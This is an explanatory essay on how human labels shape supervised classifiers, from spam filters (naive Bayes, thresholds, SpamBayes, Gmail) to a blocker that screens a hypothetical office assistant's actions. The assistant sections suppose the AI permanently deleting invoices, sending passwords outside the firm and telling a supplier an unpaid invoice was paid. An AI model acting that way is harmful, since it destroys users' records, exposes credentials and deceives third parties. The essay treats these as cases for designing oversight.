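# Human labels in supervised learning: spam filters and safer AI agents

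## What supervised learning needs from people

Supervised learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns from examples labeled by people. Each example pairs an input, such as an email, with the output a person considers right, such as "spam". After enough examples, the program can produce outputs for new, unlabeled inputs. Spam filters, a familiar case, learn from mail that people have sorted into spam (unwanted) and ham (wanted). Developers now apply the same method to software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by taking a series of actions. People label the actions as harmful or acceptable, or show the agent the right action.

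A label is the output that a person, or a stand-in for a person, attaches to an input as the right answer. The program learns from a set of labelled examples called the training set. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a category, usually with a probability. Its developers keep some labelled examples out of training, as a test set, to measure how often it errs. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on computing with language, call the labels that people assign "gold labels". Developers treat these labels as correct in both training and testing.

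Instead of labelling examples, people can write rules by hand, which is how early spam filters mostly worked. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues noted in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* that people had to tune such rules to each user's mail and revise them whenever spam changed. Labelling is easier, because someone who can't write down what separates spam from legitimate mail can usually still sort a given message.

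### Fitting a model to the labels

A simple classifier first turns a message into a list of numbers, called features: how often the word "free" occurs, for instance, or whether there is an attachment (1 for yes, 0 for no). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. An S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then squeezes the sum z into the range between 0 and 1:

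p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number p is the model's probability that the message is spam. Training adjusts the weights to bring p as close as possible to the labels. Large neural networks have far more weights and learn their own features, but supervised training fits them to labels the same way.

"Close" needs a measure, and that measure is the loss. Write the label y as 1 for spam and 0 for ham. The usual loss for one yes/no example, the cross-entropy loss, is

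L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

with natural logarithms. Only one of the two terms ever counts, because the other is multiplied by zero. Suppose the label is 1. If the model gives p = 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives p = 0.1, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30, some twenty times as much. As p approaches 0 the loss grows without limit. *Logistic Regression II*, a set of lecture notes from a Berkeley data science course, contrasts this with the squared difference between label and probability, which can never exceed 1 and so penalises a confident mistake only weakly.

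The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the simple classifier, the slope of the loss for each weight is (p − y) times the feature. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step with two features, whose values are 3 and 2, and a label of 1. The weights and the constant start at zero, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.15 and 0.10, and the constant becomes 0.05. For the same example, the updated model gives a p of about 0.67, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40.

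If the label had been 0, the weights would have moved by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The label is the algorithm's only information about which answer is right, so a wrong label changes the weights just as a right one does, and can change them more. For example, if a model already gives a spam message p = 0.9 but a careless labeller has marked it as ham, p − y is 0.9 instead of the −0.1 that the correct label would give.

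Training repeats such steps over the whole training set to bring down the average loss. A perfect fit is a bad sign, though, because the model may have fitted accidents in the data. For example, a word that occurs only in the spam half of the training set will get a very high weight, even if it occurs only there by chance. Jurafsky and Martin call this overfitting. Keeping the test set apart helps reveal it, because a model that has fitted accidents will do worse on messages it wasn't trained on.

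### Where people decide the result

People choose the categories before any learning starts. Jurafsky and Martin describe a hypothetical system that sorts mail as urgent, normal or spam. A filter with only spam and non-spam categories can't mark a message as urgent, however much data it gets. Whoever defines "spam" also has to decide cases on which users differ, such as a newsletter that someone signed up for years ago and no longer reads.

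People then label the examples, and the trained model reproduces their judgements and prejudices. Jurafsky and Martin report that some widely used classifiers for toxic language flagged harmless sentences just because they mentioned women, blind people or gay people. They list biased labellers as one possible cause, along with the choice of training texts and the design of the model, so better labelling alone might not have fixed the problem.

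Finally, people judge how bad each kind of error is. A filter estimates the probability that a message is spam, and somebody has to pick the threshold above which the filter blocks it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated blocking a wanted message as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through if the filter deletes what it blocks. If the sender is instead asked to resend the message to a private address, they considered a factor of 9 reasonable. These numbers aren't in the training set, because they depend on how much harm a lost message would do to somebody.

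### A verdict without its reason

A label records what the labeller decided but not why. Androutsopoulos and colleagues remark that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to thousands of people, not because of its wording. Their filter, which had only the words to use, still worked because the language of spam is distinctive and its topics seldom come up in legitimate mail. Sorting messages by their words therefore gave mostly the same results as sorting them by how they were sent.

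Such a stand-in can fail as soon as the mail changes. The legitimate messages in their collection all came from a mailing list for linguists. A filter could match many of the labels by treating linguistics vocabulary as a sign of wanted mail, but it would then be of little use to an accountant. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call decision rules "shortcuts" if they do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Deployed designs have this problem too. *PiMRef* (2025), a study of phishing (mail that impersonates a trusted sender), found that a few features of headers and formatting dominated the decisions of two existing detectors. One detector relied on the assumption that harmless mail typically passes through several mail servers.

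It is harder than it looks to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. In a large collection of sentence pairs, labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the word "never" appears unusually often with the label "contradiction". A model trained on this collection may or may not use that pattern. To test for such use directly, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, removed a suspect pattern from a text with the smallest possible edit, checked that the meaning relevant to the label had survived, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label dropped. Of ten suspect patterns, BERT relied on nine and its close relative RoBERTa on six, although both language models had learned from the same labelled collection.

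Labels therefore only partly determine what a model learns, and the model's design also affects it. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on the same mixture of old corporate mail, mailing-list messages and recent phishing, then tested them on unseen messages from that mixture. Gemma 2 9B classified 91% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B classified only 68% correctly.

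People can narrow the gap by choosing examples carefully. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens requests to language models. For each kind of harmful request, its training set includes harmless examples on the same topic with much the same alarming vocabulary, which is meant to leave intent as the only difference. The design is sensible, but other differences may remain. The recipe for the harmless texts calls for four to six real statutes, cases or institutions in each, and the classifier could learn to rely on any trace of that recipe instead of intent.

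Another remedy is to include the reason in the label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers trained to write out the user's intent as well as a verdict. After supervised training, the classifiers often described a harmless request correctly but still flagged it, apparently because the description contained words associated with harm.

### Counting the errors

A yes/no classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that it flags, such as a wanted message sent to the junk folder. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. "Positive" means only that the classifier flagged the item. *Logistic Regression II* uses a batch of 100 emails, 5 of which are spam. A filter might sort such a batch as follows.

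| | Labelled spam by people | Labelled ham by people |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 4 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) |
| Filter lets it through | 1 (false negative) | 93 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are spam, here 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags, here 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, here 97%. When harmful items are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are, so a filter that never flagged anything would still reach 95% accuracy on this batch, with a recall of zero. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 5%.

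All these figures compare the classifier with the labels, so a labeller's mistake can look like the model's. *PiMRef* also presents a phishing detector, and when its developers examined the detector's false positives on a collection of supposedly harmless mail, they found that some of the mail was suspicious. Conversely, if the training and test labels share a mistake, a model that reproduces it is scored as correct.

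### Learning without labels

Other kinds of machine learning need different things from people. Unsupervised learning finds regularities in unlabelled data, such as groups of similarly worded messages. It may sort mail into groups, but nothing in the data marks one group as unwanted. Language models get most of their initial training from unlabelled text, by predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this too is classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a category. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, though somebody still chooses the text. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to increase a score called the reward. The reward rates what the program did but does not show what it should have done, and people, or a program they have built, have to decide what earns a high score. Developers often combine these methods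 in one system.

### An office assistant

Suppose an office assistant, an agent built on a language model, reads, files, deletes and sends mail for its user. The user writes, "Clear out the old newsletters." The assistant finds 300 messages from addresses that send newsletters, but one of these addresses belongs to a supplier that also sends invoices. Some of the actions the assistant could take next would permanently delete the invoices.

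Human labels can influence the assistant in two ways. One is to train a separate classifier, called a blocker, on proposed actions that people have labeled harmful or acceptable. The blocker inspects each action and can stop it before it takes effect. While a spam filter classifies a message, the blocker's input includes the user's instruction, what the assistant has found so far and the proposed action. People would label deleting all 300 messages "harmful" and moving them to an archive folder "acceptable". A false positive stops the assistant from doing something the user wanted, and a false negative lets it delete the invoices.

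People can instead label each situation with the right action, called a demonstration, which the assistant learns to copy. Here the demonstration might be to archive the plain newsletters and ask the user about the supplier. A demonstration provides more information than a label of "harmful" because it picks out one course of action from many possible ones. But it takes longer to produce, and the labeller has to know how to do the job.

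Both routes have the problem of missing reasons. If every harmful example in the training set is a deletion, a blocker can fit the labels perfectly by blocking deletions, and it may then allow an email that forwards the invoices to a stranger. An assistant that copies demonstrations may likewise learn to ask about suppliers but never about the tax office. A spam filter's verdict on one message does not ordinarily affect the next message to arrive, but each of the assistant's actions changes what it encounters next. If it deletes the invoices, they will be missing from the mailbox when it is later asked to pay the supplier.

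## Training a spam filter from labelled mail

Naive Bayes is one of the simplest ways to train a spam filter. For each word, a program counts how many messages labelled spam and how many labelled ham (legitimate mail) contain it, then uses these counts to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam. The method is named after Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. It is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, so a reader can trace how a single label affects the decision to block a message.

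### Counting words and multiplying odds

Suppose someone has labelled 100 messages, 40 as spam and 60 as ham, and the filter looks for only two words.

| | Spam (40 messages) | Ham (60 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "free" | 20 | 3 |
| Contain "meeting" | 2 | 24 |

The calculation starts with the odds of spam before the filter processes any words. These odds are the probability of spam divided by the probability of ham, here 40/60, or 0.667.

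The filter then needs the probability that a spam message contains "free", and the same for a ham message. The obvious estimates are 20/40 and 3/60, but such fractions cause trouble when a count is zero. If no ham message happened to contain "free", the estimate for ham would be zero, and every new message with that word would come out as certain spam, whatever else was in it. Add-one smoothing prevents this. The program adds 1 to each count and 2 to the number of messages in the class, as if it had seen one more message with the word and one more without it. *The Bernoulli model*, a section of a 2008 textbook, explains that the number is 2 because a word has two possible states in a message, present or absent. For "free" the smoothed probabilities are

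in spam: (20 + 1) / (40 + 2) = 0.500

in ham: (3 + 1) / (60 + 2) = 0.0645

For "meeting" they are 3/42, or 0.071, in spam and 25/62, or 0.403, in ham.

Now a new message arrives that contains "free" but not "meeting". Since "free" is 0.500 / 0.0645 = 7.75 times as likely in spam as in ham, the filter multiplies the odds by 7.75. The missing "meeting" is evidence too. A spam message lacks the word with probability 0.929 and a ham message with probability 0.597, which gives a ratio of 1.556. The result is

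0.667 × 7.75 × 1.556 = 8.04

Odds of 8.04 correspond to a probability of 8.04 / (1 + 8.04), or 0.889. Bayes' theorem justifies multiplying the odds by the ratio for one word. The naive assumption lets the filter do the same for every other word without accounting for which words tend to occur together.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The logarithm of 8.04 is 2.08, and the sigmoid function turns 2.08 back into 0.889. Naive Bayes therefore has the same form as the classifier that adds up weighted features, but it gets its weights by counting instead of gradient descent. Adding or correcting a label changes a few counts, so the program can update the filter at once.

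This version of naive Bayes records only whether a word is present. *The Bernoulli model* notes that this version often makes mistakes on long documents, because one occurrence of a word counts as much as fifty. A long report from a colleague that uses "free" once gets the same factor of 7.75 as an advertisement that repeats it in every line. Another version, the multinomial model, counts every occurrence and ignores absent words.

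### What a changed label does

Suppose a second person labels the same 100 messages and marks the three ham messages containing "free" as spam. They might be shop newsletters, which people often disagree about. None of the three contains "meeting". There are now 43 spam and 57 ham messages, and "free" occurs in 23 of the spam and none of the ham. The starting odds rise to 0.754. The factor for "free" becomes (24/45) / (1/59), or 31.5, and the factor for the missing "meeting" becomes 1.62. The odds that the new message is spam come to 38.4, a probability of 0.975.

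If the filter blocks everything above 0.9, the three changed labels make it block a message it would have delivered. Changing just one label would have been enough, since that raises the probability to 0.919. Almost all of the increase comes from the factor for "free", which has quadrupled. Those three messages were the only wanted mail in the training set that contained the word.

The new labels also affect messages unlike the three that the second person relabelled:

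| New message contains | Probability of spam, first labels | Probability of spam, changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 0.889 | 0.975 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 0.478 | 0.789 |
| neither word | 0.357 | 0.367 |
| "meeting" only | 0.059 | 0.053 |

With the changed labels, the filter rates a colleague's invitation to a meeting with free lunch as probable spam, up from about even odds. Without smoothing, it would have rated the invitation as certain spam.

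A larger training set reduces the effect. With ten times as many messages in the same proportions, changing three labels moves the first row only from 0.911 to 0.920. But a large collection contains many rare words with counts as small as the 3 in this example, and a few wrong labels can still distort those counts.

The independence assumption causes a different error, one that more data does not fix. If the filter also looks for "offer", which occurs in exactly the same messages as "free", the second word adds no information. The filter still multiplies by 7.75 a second time, and under the first set of labels the probability rises from 0.889 to 0.984. Many words in real mail occur together, so the filter's probabilities tend towards 0 or 1. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that naive Bayes probabilities are usually too extreme for this kind of reason,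 but that the method tends to rank examples correctly. A message scored 0.99 is probably more likely to be spam than one scored 0.95, even if both numbers are wrong.

### From costs to a threshold

Whether 0.889 is high enough to block a message depends on how bad the two possible errors are. Let p be the probability that the message is spam. If the filter blocks it, the chance of having blocked a wanted message is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

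(1 − p) × cost of a false positive < p × cost of a false negative

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse it is to block a wanted message than to let spam through. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If blocking a wanted message is 9 times as bad, it is 9/10, and if it is 999 times as bad, it is 999/1000. In terms of odds, the filter should block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed this ratio. The example message has odds of 8.04 under the first labels, so blocking it makes sense only for someone who considers losing a wanted message less than about eight times as bad as finding spam in the inbox. Under the changed labels, that limit rises to 38. At a ratio of 999, the filter should let the message through under either set of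 labels.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan derives a more general one, which subtracts the cost of the correct decision on an item from the cost of the wrong one. Costs can also differ from item to item, as in Elkan's example of a bank that must approve or refuse credit card purchases. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%, which means refusing many large purchases that are probably legitimate. A mail filter could similarly require more certainty before blocking an invoice than before blocking an advertisement, if it could tell them apart.

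The formula also needs a probability that fits the user's mail. In the worked example, 40% of the training messages are spam. If only 20% of the user's mail is spam, the starting odds should be 0.25, and the example message's probability of being spam is 0.751 instead of 0.889. Elkan gives a formula for this conversion, which holds as long as only the proportions of spam and ham have changed, not the characteristics of either.

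Naive Bayes still exaggerates its probabilities, so Elkan advises finding the working threshold by experiment. The developer scores a set of labelled messages that the filter was not trained on, adds up the errors at each possible threshold, weighted by how serious they are, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. Because naive Bayes usually ranks messages well, some threshold will give roughly the result the formula was meant to produce, even if its value differs from the calculated one.

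### An early trial on real mail

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built a naive Bayes spam filter. They considered losing a wanted message far worse than seeing an unwanted one, so the filter blocked a message only if it estimated the probability of spam at more than 99.9%. They did not believe that naive Bayes gives accurate probabilities, but judged from the values it produced that this threshold was still reasonable.

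Their first collection held 1,789 real messages, of which people had labelled 1,578 as spam and 211 as legitimate. The researchers trained the filter on the earliest 1,538 messages and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. This matches real use, where a filter has to classify new mail using labels from older mail. A random split would have let the filter learn from messages sent after the ones in the test, perhaps including near-copies from the same advertiser.

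The filter dropped words that appeared fewer than three times in the collection. From the rest, it kept the 500 features with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Sahami and colleagues tested three sets of features. The first contained only words. The second added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21". The third also included about 20 properties beyond the wording, such as the type of the sender's address, whether the message had attachments, whether it came through a mailing list, what time it arrived, and how much of the subject line consisted of symbols such as "$". Most of these properties came from one short brainstorming meeting. The percentages the researchers report correspond to the following counts.

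| Features | Spam caught, of 175 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 165 | 5 |
| Words and phrases | 165 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and other properties | 172 | 0 |

All three runs used the same labels, so the whole gain came from giving the filter better features. People supplied the knowledge behind those features, as they had supplied the labels. Some of that knowledge amounted to shortcuts, such as the facts that most spam arrived at night and hardly any came from university addresses.

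The filter blocked none of the 76 legitimate messages, but the test was far too small to show that its error rate was anywhere near as low as one in a thousand. A filter that wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of letting all 76 through.

Sahami and colleagues then tried more detailed labels. Much of the spam advertised pornography and much of the rest offered ways to get rich, so they expected a filter to do better if it learned the two kinds separately. They labelled 1,183 messages twice, once as legitimate or junk and once as legitimate, pornographic junk or other junk. They used 916 of the messages for training and 267 for testing. When they scored the version with three labels, they counted a spam message as caught even if the filter put it in the wrong junk category.

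Even with this generous scoring, the filter did much worse with three labels than with two. It missed 44 of 191 spam messages, up from 11, and blocked 7 of 76 legitimate ones, up from 2. The researchers think the main reason is that dividing the spam left fewer examples of each kind, which made the probability estimates less reliable. They also point out that some features separate spam from legitimate mail very well but do little to separate one kind of spam from the other. The experiment shows that a correct and more informative label can make a filter worse, but it covers only one small collection and one type of classifier, and the extra labels might have helped with much more mail.

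### One week of one person's mail

The researchers describe a flaw in their test collections. The messages came from people's mail folders, and the owners had already read and deleted much of their legitimate mail, so "legitimate" in effect meant mail that somebody had wanted to keep. A filter in use also has to let through legitimate mail that people read once and delete, such as announcements.

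For a more realistic trial, Sahami and colleagues trained the filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over the previous year, each labelled spam or legitimate. They then ran it on the 222 messages the user received the following week, 45 of which the user judged to be spam.

| | User judged it spam | User judged it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked it | 36 | 3 |
| Filter let it through | 9 | 174 |

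The filter caught 80% of the spam, much less than in the earlier tests, and 92% of what it blocked was spam. Of the three legitimate messages it blocked, one was a piece of spam that somebody had forwarded to the user, with the words "Check out this spam..." above the full original text. The other two were stories about hype in the web search industry from a news service to which the user subscribed, and the user did not consider them very important. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the user would have lost no significant information if the three messages were blocked, and that such a filter was ready for commercial use.

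This conclusion is more lenient than the threshold the researchers had chosen. A threshold of 99.9% means that blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages into the inbox, yet they dismissed three blocked messages as unimportant after seeing what they were. They may well have been right about these three, but the filter had no information about importance, so it could also have blocked an important message, such as a job offer with several exclamation marks.

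Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed a measure that shows this tension by comparing the harm done with a filter to the harm done without one. Each spam message the user has to delete by hand counts as 1, and each legitimate message the filter blocks counts as much as the chosen ratio. In the week of the trial, the total would have been 45 without a filter. With the filter, it was 9 plus three times the ratio. The filter was therefore worth having only if a blocked legitimate message was less than 12 times as bad as a missed spam message. At a ratio of 999, the total with the filter was 3,006, about 67 times the total without it.

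Androutsopoulos and colleagues met the same difficulty in their own tests, on 2,412 messages from the linguists' mailing list and 481 spam messages. One version of the filter caught about 74% of the spam and blocked only around two legitimate messages. At a ratio of 999, those two mistakes made its weighted error more than four times that of using no filter. The filter did better than no filter at that ratio only when it used exactly 300 features, reduced each word to its base form and trained on the full training set. They concluded that nobody should let such a filter delete mail. At ratios of 9 and 1, meant for blocked mail that the sender can send again, the filter was consistently better than none.

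A developer can reduce the harm from false positives by changing what happens to blocked mail, even without improving the classifier.

### Letting the filter be unsure

SpamBayes is a free filter that volunteers began writing in August 2002. Its users label messages only as ham (legitimate mail) or spam, but the filter sorts new mail into ham, spam and "unsure".

The project started from *A Plan for Spam*, an essay in which the programmer Paul Graham claimed that by combining the spam probabilities of individual words he missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the volunteers found that his way of combining them gave nearly all messages scores close to 0 or 1, even when the scores were wrong, so a fair number of wanted messages were scored as certain spam. Raising the threshold does not help much with such messages.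 An alternative by Gary Robinson, another contributor, had the opposite fault, because its scores for wanted mail and spam overlapped so much that the best threshold was hard to find and varied from user to user.

Robinson then suggested the method that SpamBayes adopted, which Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* describes. The program runs two statistical tests on the words of a message, both based on the chi-squared distribution. One produces a number S, which is high if the message resembles the spam in the training set, and the other produces a number H, which is high if it resembles the ham. The program then combines them into one score between 0 and 1. A suitable formula is (1 + S − H) / 2, which gives 0.98 for a typical spam message with S = 0.98 and H = 0.02. The score is close to 0.5 if the message resembles both classes (0.51 for S = 0.95 and H = 0.93) or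 neither (both numbers near zero).

Naive Bayes cannot make this distinction because it keeps only the ratio between the classes. If twenty words point strongly to spam and fifteen point strongly to ham, the remaining five words' worth of evidence is enough for a very confident spam verdict. *How low can you go?* (Peters, 2003), a message to the project's mailing list, describes how the new method turned such "spectacular failures" into scores near 0.50. Tim Peters, who wrote much of the original code, had tested the method the year before on 20,000 ham and 14,000 spam messages. With a single cutoff at 0.70, it blocked 3 wanted messages and missed 11 spam messages.

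The earlier argument about error penalties also applies to the third option, asking the user. Suppose the penalty is 1 for letting spam through, 9 for blocking a wanted message, and 0.3 for asking the user to look at a message. Asking has a lower expected penalty than letting the message through when p is above 0.3, and a lower one than blocking when 9 × (1 − p) is more than 0.3, that is, when p is below about 0.967. The filter should therefore send messages between these two limits to the user. The example message with "free" and without "meeting", at 0.889, would go to the unsure folder, but under the changed labels, at 0.975, the filter would still block it. An unsure range helps with messages that are hard to classify, but not when wrong labels push p outside that range.

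By default, SpamBayes classes mail that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 as unsure. Meyer, one of the developers, explains in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, a report on a 2005 competition, that the range is lopsided because users mind false positives more than missed spam. Typically, between 1% and 5% of mail falls in this range. He says that users usually see no false positives because the messages that would have been false positives go into the unsure folder instead. People will read through a short folder of doubtful messages, whereas they tend to overlook a wanted message among hundreds of spam messages. But they have to sort more messages by hand than a two-way filter would have got wrong.

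Messages that users find hard to label also seem to be hard for the filter to classify. A typical example is an advertisement from a company the user does business with. It uses the language of spam, so the filter is likely to have trouble classifying it the first time. Once the user has labelled it as ham, the filter can learn from the company's name and the way it addresses its customers.

SpamBayes therefore recommends that users label only the filter's mistakes and the unsure messages. Meyer expected this to work clearly better than labelling everything, but in the competition the version trained on everything did slightly better on a measure that covers all possible thresholds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling method, because the two versions also differed in whether they looked at pairs of words, and the competition's rules forced Meyer to replace the unsure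 range with a single threshold. He chose 0.6, fairly arbitrarily by his own account.

The volunteers also learned that a poor choice of training messages can easily mislead a filter, even if every label is correct. *Background Reading* describes several people who trained the filter on recent spam and old ham. It quickly learned to treat any message dated 2001 as wanted. In one of the competition's collections, nearly half of the ham came from mailing lists. After training on some 3,000 list messages labelled as ham, the filter treated the lists' standard wording as strong evidence of wanted mail and let through 40 spam messages sent through a list.

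### Reports from Gmail users

SpamBayes learns from the labels of one person or a small group. A large mail provider can collect a label each time any of its users clicks a button to report spam. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, an undated post by Kumaran, a Google product manager, describes Gmail's system as "machine learning powered by user feedback". According to the post, the filters learn when a user marks a message as spam or signals that a sender's mail is welcome. They also consider the sender's internet address and domain, and whether the sender has proved its identity.

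All of this is Google's own description. Kumaran does not explain how much a report counts against the other signals, or how Google deals with people who report a newsletter to avoid the effort of unsubscribing. He also claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. This figure is a recall, unrelated to the 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used. He does not give the share of wanted mail that Gmail blocks by mistake, so the recall alone is weak evidence of how good the filter is. The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged a Gmail fault on January 24, 2026, which put promotional mail into inboxes and added needless spam warnings.

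Google has relied on user reports to defend itself in a political dispute. In August 2025 US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned the company not to suppress mail from Republicans. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), a Google spokesperson replied that the filters use objective signals and treat all senders alike. Her examples included whether people mark a particular message as spam and whether an advertising agency sends large amounts of mail that people often mark as spam. If that is how the filter works, a campaign can suffer because users disliked mail from the agency's other clients. Treating senders equally also does not guarantee equal results, because the reports record what users find unwelcome. The US Federal Election Commission and a federal judge had both dismissed complaints of bias in 2023.

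User reports also have a direct role in a scheme for political committees that Google announced for September 8, 2026. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, writes that a participating committee must verify its domain and keep the share of its messages that users mark as spam below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. Horne describes the scheme as a way around the usual spam filtering, which applies again to senders who break the rules. But Cocito (2026), writing for a company that sells campaign software, says in *Gmail Verified Sender Program* that the scheme does not bypass the filters or guarantee a place in the inbox.

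## Writing the labelling rule and checking that people apply it alike

Gmail users who report a message as spam apply their own idea of spam. An organisation that recruits labellers can instead give them a labelling rule, written instructions for deciding which label an item gets. The rule has to turn a purpose, such as keeping junk out of inboxes, into questions that a labeller can answer from the item itself. Two people check the rule by labelling the same items independently, and whoever wrote it looks at where their labels differ.

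### A definition of spam

SpamBayes entered the 2005 competition held by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). When the organisers labelled the messages, they followed a definition of spam as "unsolicited, unwanted email that was sent indiscriminately", directly or indirectly, by a sender with "no current relationship with the recipient" (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009, *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*).

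A message has to meet all of these conditions to count as spam. An unsolicited job offer from a stranger isn't spam if the stranger did not send it indiscriminately. An advertisement that an airline sends to a million past passengers isn't spam either, because the airline has a relationship with them. None of the conditions concerns wording, so a labeller who follows the definition can't mark a message as spam just because it contains "FREE!".

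Some of the conditions are hard for anyone but the recipient to check. An outsider can't tell from an advertisement whether the recipient wanted it or had ever flown with the airline. The word "current" is also vague, because a relationship with a shop has no obvious end. A rule could set a cutoff, for example by treating the relationship as current if the recipient bought something within the past two years. The cutoff would be arbitrary, but two labellers with the same facts would then choose the same label.

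### Gray mail

Even a precise definition will not match what every user wants. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) uses the term "gray mail" for messages that people could reasonably consider either spam or good, such as newsletters and legitimate advertisements. It cites an estimate that two-thirds of email users like to receive unsolicited commercial mail from companies they have done business with, while one-third consider it spam. If TREC's definition makes such mail ham, a third of users will find mail they consider spam in their inboxes. Users also change their minds, for example when they tire of a newsletter.

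To find gray mail, which people disagree about whether to call spam, Yih and colleagues looked for identical messages that many Hotmail users had received and labelled. They treated a group of more than ten such messages as gray if between 20% and 80% of the labels were "spam". They then trained a detector on these groups and tested it on 418 other messages, 163 of which they had judged to be gray themselves. It was the most precise of the four methods they compared, except when it had to find nearly all the gray mail. A simpler method, which assumes that a message is gray if an ordinary spam filter can't classify it confidently, did worse over most of the range. The researchers suspect that this is because the filter's doubtful cases include spam that it only partly recognises.

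The researchers reduced missed spam by roughly 2% to 6% at low false positive rates by using separate filters for gray mail and other mail. A follow-up study, *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on gray mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account. A filter with a simple model of those preferences caught up to 40% more of the spam in gray mail. Whoever writes the labelling rule has to either impose one policy on gray mail for everyone or let each user decide.

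### A rule for the office assistant

Suppose the firm using the fictional office assistant wants labels to train a blocker, the classifier that can stop the assistant's actions. The firm wants to prevent lasting harm without constantly interrupting users. Its labelling rule might include these examples.

| | Acceptable | Ask first | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: irreversible deletion | Moves newsletters to a folder from which the user can restore them | Permanently deletes messages when the record doesn't show that all of them fit the user's request | Permanently deletes messages that the firm has told staff to keep |
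| Security: passwords | Sends a customer the public link for resetting their own password | Sends a password to a colleague whom the user has not named | Sends a password to an address outside the firm, whoever asked for it |
| Ethics: deceiving a recipient | Declines an invitation without giving a reason | Tells a supplier that payment is on its way when the record doesn't confirm this | Tells a supplier that the firm has paid an invoice when the record shows it has not |

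A labeller can decide each of these cases from the user's instruction, the assistant's earlier steps and the proposed action. The firm can define "outside the firm" with a list of its own mail domains, so labellers don't have to judge whether a contractor counts as staff. Deception is harder to define because it depends on what the recipient will come to believe. Under the rule in the table, labellers avoid this problem by comparing the assistant's statement with the record, but a true statement can still mislead. If the assistant has just deleted a supplier's invoice and then writes that the firm pays all the invoices in its mailbox within 30 days, the current rule would allow the message.

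The firm also has to decide how many labels to use. The earlier two-label scheme counted deleting all 300 messages from newsletter senders as harmful. With three labels, it becomes "ask first", since the user does want the newsletters gone and can quickly say what to do about the supplier's invoices. With two labels, labellers have fewer boundaries to disagree about and each label has more examples, which matters because the filter of Sahami and colleagues got worse when they divided spam into two kinds. But a blocker then has to treat a doubtful deletion the same way as a leaked password. If it starts with three labels, the firm can also merge "ask first" with "harmful" later, whereas splitting a label means going through the items again.

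The label "ask first" means that the assistant should ask the user, not that the labeller is unsure. Labellers who can't tell which part of the rule applies need a separate option for saying so. Otherwise they will mark unclear cases "ask first", which trains the assistant to interrupt the user, and whoever wrote the rule won't learn that it was unclear.

Another choice is whether to label single steps or whole runs. A blocker has to decide before an action takes effect, so its training examples should show only what was known at that moment. A label on a whole run doesn't show which of twenty steps was wrong, and labellers who see the whole run may judge it by how things turned out. But some harm is visible only across several steps. The assistant might copy a password into a shared document and later invite an outsider to edit the document, and the invitation would look ordinary by itself.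 Labellers can catch this if they see each step with everything before it, though they then have more to read.

The firm can also ask labellers to give reasons for their verdicts. Reasons show which part of the rule each labeller applied and can reveal that two people reached the same verdict on different grounds. But Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that written reasons add a lot of work and can be unreliable, because people often can't report how they reached a decision and instead justify it afterwards. Having labellers pick the relevant clause from a list takes less work and makes their answers easier to compare.

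### Safety Sentry

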